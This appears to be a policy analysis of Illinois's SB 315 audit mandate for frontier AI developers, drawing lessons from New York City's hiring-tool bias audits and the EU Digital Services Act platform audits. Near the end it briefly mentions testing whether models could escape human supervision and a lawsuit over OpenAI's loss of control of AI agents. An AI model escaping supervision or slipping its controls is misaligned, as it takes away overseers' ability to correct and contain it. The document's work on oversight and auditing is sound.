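Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, so nobody knows yet how developers will respond, but two older mandates have been in force since 2023. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. Few New York employers have published an audit, while nearly all the platforms covered by the EU mandate have. However, the platforms' auditors often avoided the hardest questions.

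### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. Each year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how the tool treats people of different races and sexes, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

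The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool without violating that law.

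About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than anything else. Employers judge for themselves whether this is so. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law, decided that it doesn't apply or never used such a tool, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

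Employers with bad results also had a reason not to publish them. Nearly all the ratios in the published reports were above 0.8. The researchers suspected selective publication, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes their explanation that lawyers may consider breaking the law "less risky" than handing evidence to people who might sue. The fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An AI developer facing a modest fine might also decide that breaking the law is less risky than publishing a bad audit.

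For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

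Many of the audits were also weak. Most showed no ratio below 0.8, but they often left out applicants whose race or sex the employer didn't know. In the example above, suppose the tool also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex. The women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120, and their ratio to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. A Stanford study described by Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, also found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate.

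The auditors were not always to blame. Most employers rent their tools from software companies, which the city's law doesn't cover, and auditors have complained that they struggled to get the data they needed. SB 315 avoids this problem because the company that must hire the auditor also built the model.

New York City did little to enforce its AI hiring law. The state comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the comptroller's staff called its hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

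The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the department also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and is paying more attention to algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could show how many of the employers that published no audit broke the law, since officials can demand records that students can't.

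### Large platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Officials designate the companies, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. All 19 services covered in the first round published an audit in late 2024. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services then covered had published one. The other two, Temu and a pornography site, were designated only in mid-2024.

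There were also enough auditors. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). These firms already had staff, clients and standard procedures.

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG has an interest in showing that the audits work.

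| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Services audited** | 19 | 23 |
| **Negative overall opinions** | 16 | 19 |
| **Negative opinions on individual duties** | 11% | 6% |
| **Positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Positive** | 72% | 79% |

The overall opinions make the audits look harsher than they were, because failing a single duty can make the whole opinion negative. Auditors were toughest on duties that are easy to check. In the second round, 43% of the reports gave a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly told people who reported content what it had decided and how to appeal.

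Auditors were much gentler on the duty closest to frontier AI, which is to assess and reduce risks to society. In the first round, only X received a negative opinion on it. Holznagel (2025) gives part of the reason in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on what the law meant. Where the act used a vague word, EY quoted Meta's definition, which partly turned an audit against a public standard into a claims audit. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Facebook interpreted that as at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions too weak.

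The accounting firms also declined to vouch for the platforms' algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems, although recommendation algorithms cause many of the risks the act is meant to reduce. If an AI audit had the same disclaimer, the auditor would check the developer's paperwork but not the model.

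Auditors withheld other opinions because the European Commission, which enforces the act, was already investigating. In the first round, this left four platforms with no opinion on some or all of their main risk duties. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Article 37 of the act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets auditors explain why they could not assess something. But Holznagel points out that the platforms had cooperated fully, so the auditors could have reported what they found.

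X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did so, criticizing how X assessed the risks of its recommendation system and advertising even though the Commission was investigating the same duties. X refused to carry out the recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on those duties. The percentages in the table appear to exclude withheld opinions, so replacing a negative opinion with a withheld one lowers the share of negatives even if the platform hasn't improved. Some platforms did fix problems between the two rounds, but nobody has worked out how much of the change came from those fixes and how much from more lenient auditing.

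The Commission doesn't seem to have relied much on the audits. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations, which KPMG traces to the Commission's own requests for information. Two ended in binding commitments, and one ended in a €120 million fine against X for breaking transparency rules. That investigation began in 2023, about a year before the first audits appeared. Albert notes that, as of December 2025, the Commission had neither objected to the withheld opinions nor said whether FTI's findings influenced its investigation of X.

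### Who could audit a frontier developer?

Companies will probably carry out the audits Illinois requires, because SB 315 resembles the European law more than New York's. It covers a handful of well-known companies and requires them to publish a summary and send the state a copy. Some null compliance is still possible, since a company's revenue is usually known but the computing power it used to train a model often isn't. The state could solve most of this problem by asking companies to declare how much they used.

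It is harder to say who would do the audits well. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments still relied on public information and products that anyone could use. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have since placed teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they get much more access. These groups are among the best qualified, but each examines only part of a company. Accenture, which Anthropic also hired, has far more staff but a much shorter record of testing frontier models.

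The number of people needed is fairly small. If SB 315 covers ten companies and each audit takes six people four months, like Apollo's work at OpenAI, the audits would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time for a year. If a company-wide audit needs three times as many people, the figure rises to 60. But the duty begins on the same day for every company that already qualifies, and if all ten audits started together, these larger teams would require 180 people at once. SB 315 allows the audits to be spread over the year, which would reduce the number needed at any one time.

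Finding the right mix of skills will be more difficult. In its guidelines for policymakers, the Center for Democracy and Technology says that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, as well as people who can examine incentives inside the company, Jefferson Public Radio reports. A small non-profit is unlikely to have all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and that an accreditation program endorse auditors in particular specialties. Under such a program, an accounting firm could examine a developer's internal controls while METR tested whether the developer's models could escape human supervision.

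AB 1405's ban on auditors assessing their own work will further reduce the supply of auditors. If more of the best evaluators advise developers in 2027, fewer will be free to audit those developers in 2028.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in SB 315 comes from financial auditing, where it refers to rules on how an auditor should plan the work, gather enough evidence, stay independent and report. An AI auditor could follow most of those rules today. But financial auditors also have accounting principles, which define terms such as revenue, so they can tell whether a figure is correct. Frontier AI has no equivalent that defines adequate testing or an acceptable risk of a cyberattack.

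In Illinois, the developer's own safety framework fills much of that gap. If a promise in it is vague, an auditor could follow every professional rule by asking the company what it meant and confirming that it did what it described. EY did something very similar with Facebook's definition of "frequently". A better auditor would report that the promise was too vague to test, which SB 315 does not prevent.

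Several bodies are writing standards that could help, but none has covered the whole job:

- The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI risks in 2023 and one for the bodies that certify companies against it in 2025. The first mainly concerns whether a company has a sound process, and sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.
- European standards bodies are drafting technical standards for the EU's AI Act, mainly for high-risk products such as hiring tools.
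- California's criteria for independent verification organizations, due by May 2027, will say who is qualified to audit.
- The companies that signed the White House accord are to adopt minimum standards, but only for their own controls.

If an auditor did very little work, Illinois's attorney general might have to persuade a court that the audit fell below accepted practice. The court would probably look at what other auditors do, but there will be few others in 2028. The first audits could therefore set the standard for later ones. Holznagel warns of the same danger in Europe, where the first round of audits was weak and most platforms kept their auditors for the second.

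### Will a mandate produce good auditors or cheap audits?

Supporters of mandates can argue that firms won't train auditors until they can count on customers. The European experience supports this, at least on the number of auditors, since every platform in the first round found one. New York's law also created some business for bias auditors, despite poor enforcement. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can also stop companies from testing their models merely for show.

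Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, by contrast, expects mandates to lower the quality of audits. He says organizations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and assessors then find it harder to get the support they need to change a company. The missing data in New York and the borrowed definitions in Europe fit his prediction. But neither case shows that the mandate made audits worse, because most of these companies would probably have published no audit without it.

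Both effects seem likely in Illinois. Within a year or two, a mandate can bring in firms willing to sign a report, but it doesn't give them the expertise or a reason to be thorough. How many of the first audits are useful will depend partly on what happens in 2027.

Trial runs of a full SB 315 audit in 2027 would help most, because developers and auditors would learn which records the auditor needs and which promises are too vague to check. The broader assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early that year could serve as one trial, and the accord's signatories could run others with the auditors they have promised to hire. If developers wait until late 2027, they will probably turn to large firms with a ready-made checklist, because smaller specialist groups will not have time to hire staff.

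Illinois could also decide questions that European officials left open, such as whether an auditor can withhold an opinion because of a pending lawsuit. California is suing OpenAI over its loss of control of AI agents, and that case may still be in court in 2028. An auditor that followed the accounting firms' practice in Europe might decline to say whether OpenAI had kept its promises about controlling agents, which is what the public would most want to know. Illinois's emergency management agency could issue guidance that a pending case is not a sufficient reason to withhold an opinion.

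Someone competent also has to read the audit reports. When New York City's staff reviewed 32 audits, they missed at least 16 possible violations that the comptroller's staff found in the same audits. Those audits mostly contained simple ratios, and a report on a frontier developer will be far harder to judge. Illinois may also see only a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results. Reviewers could begin with the trial audits in 2027, before developers choose their auditors for the first compulsory round.
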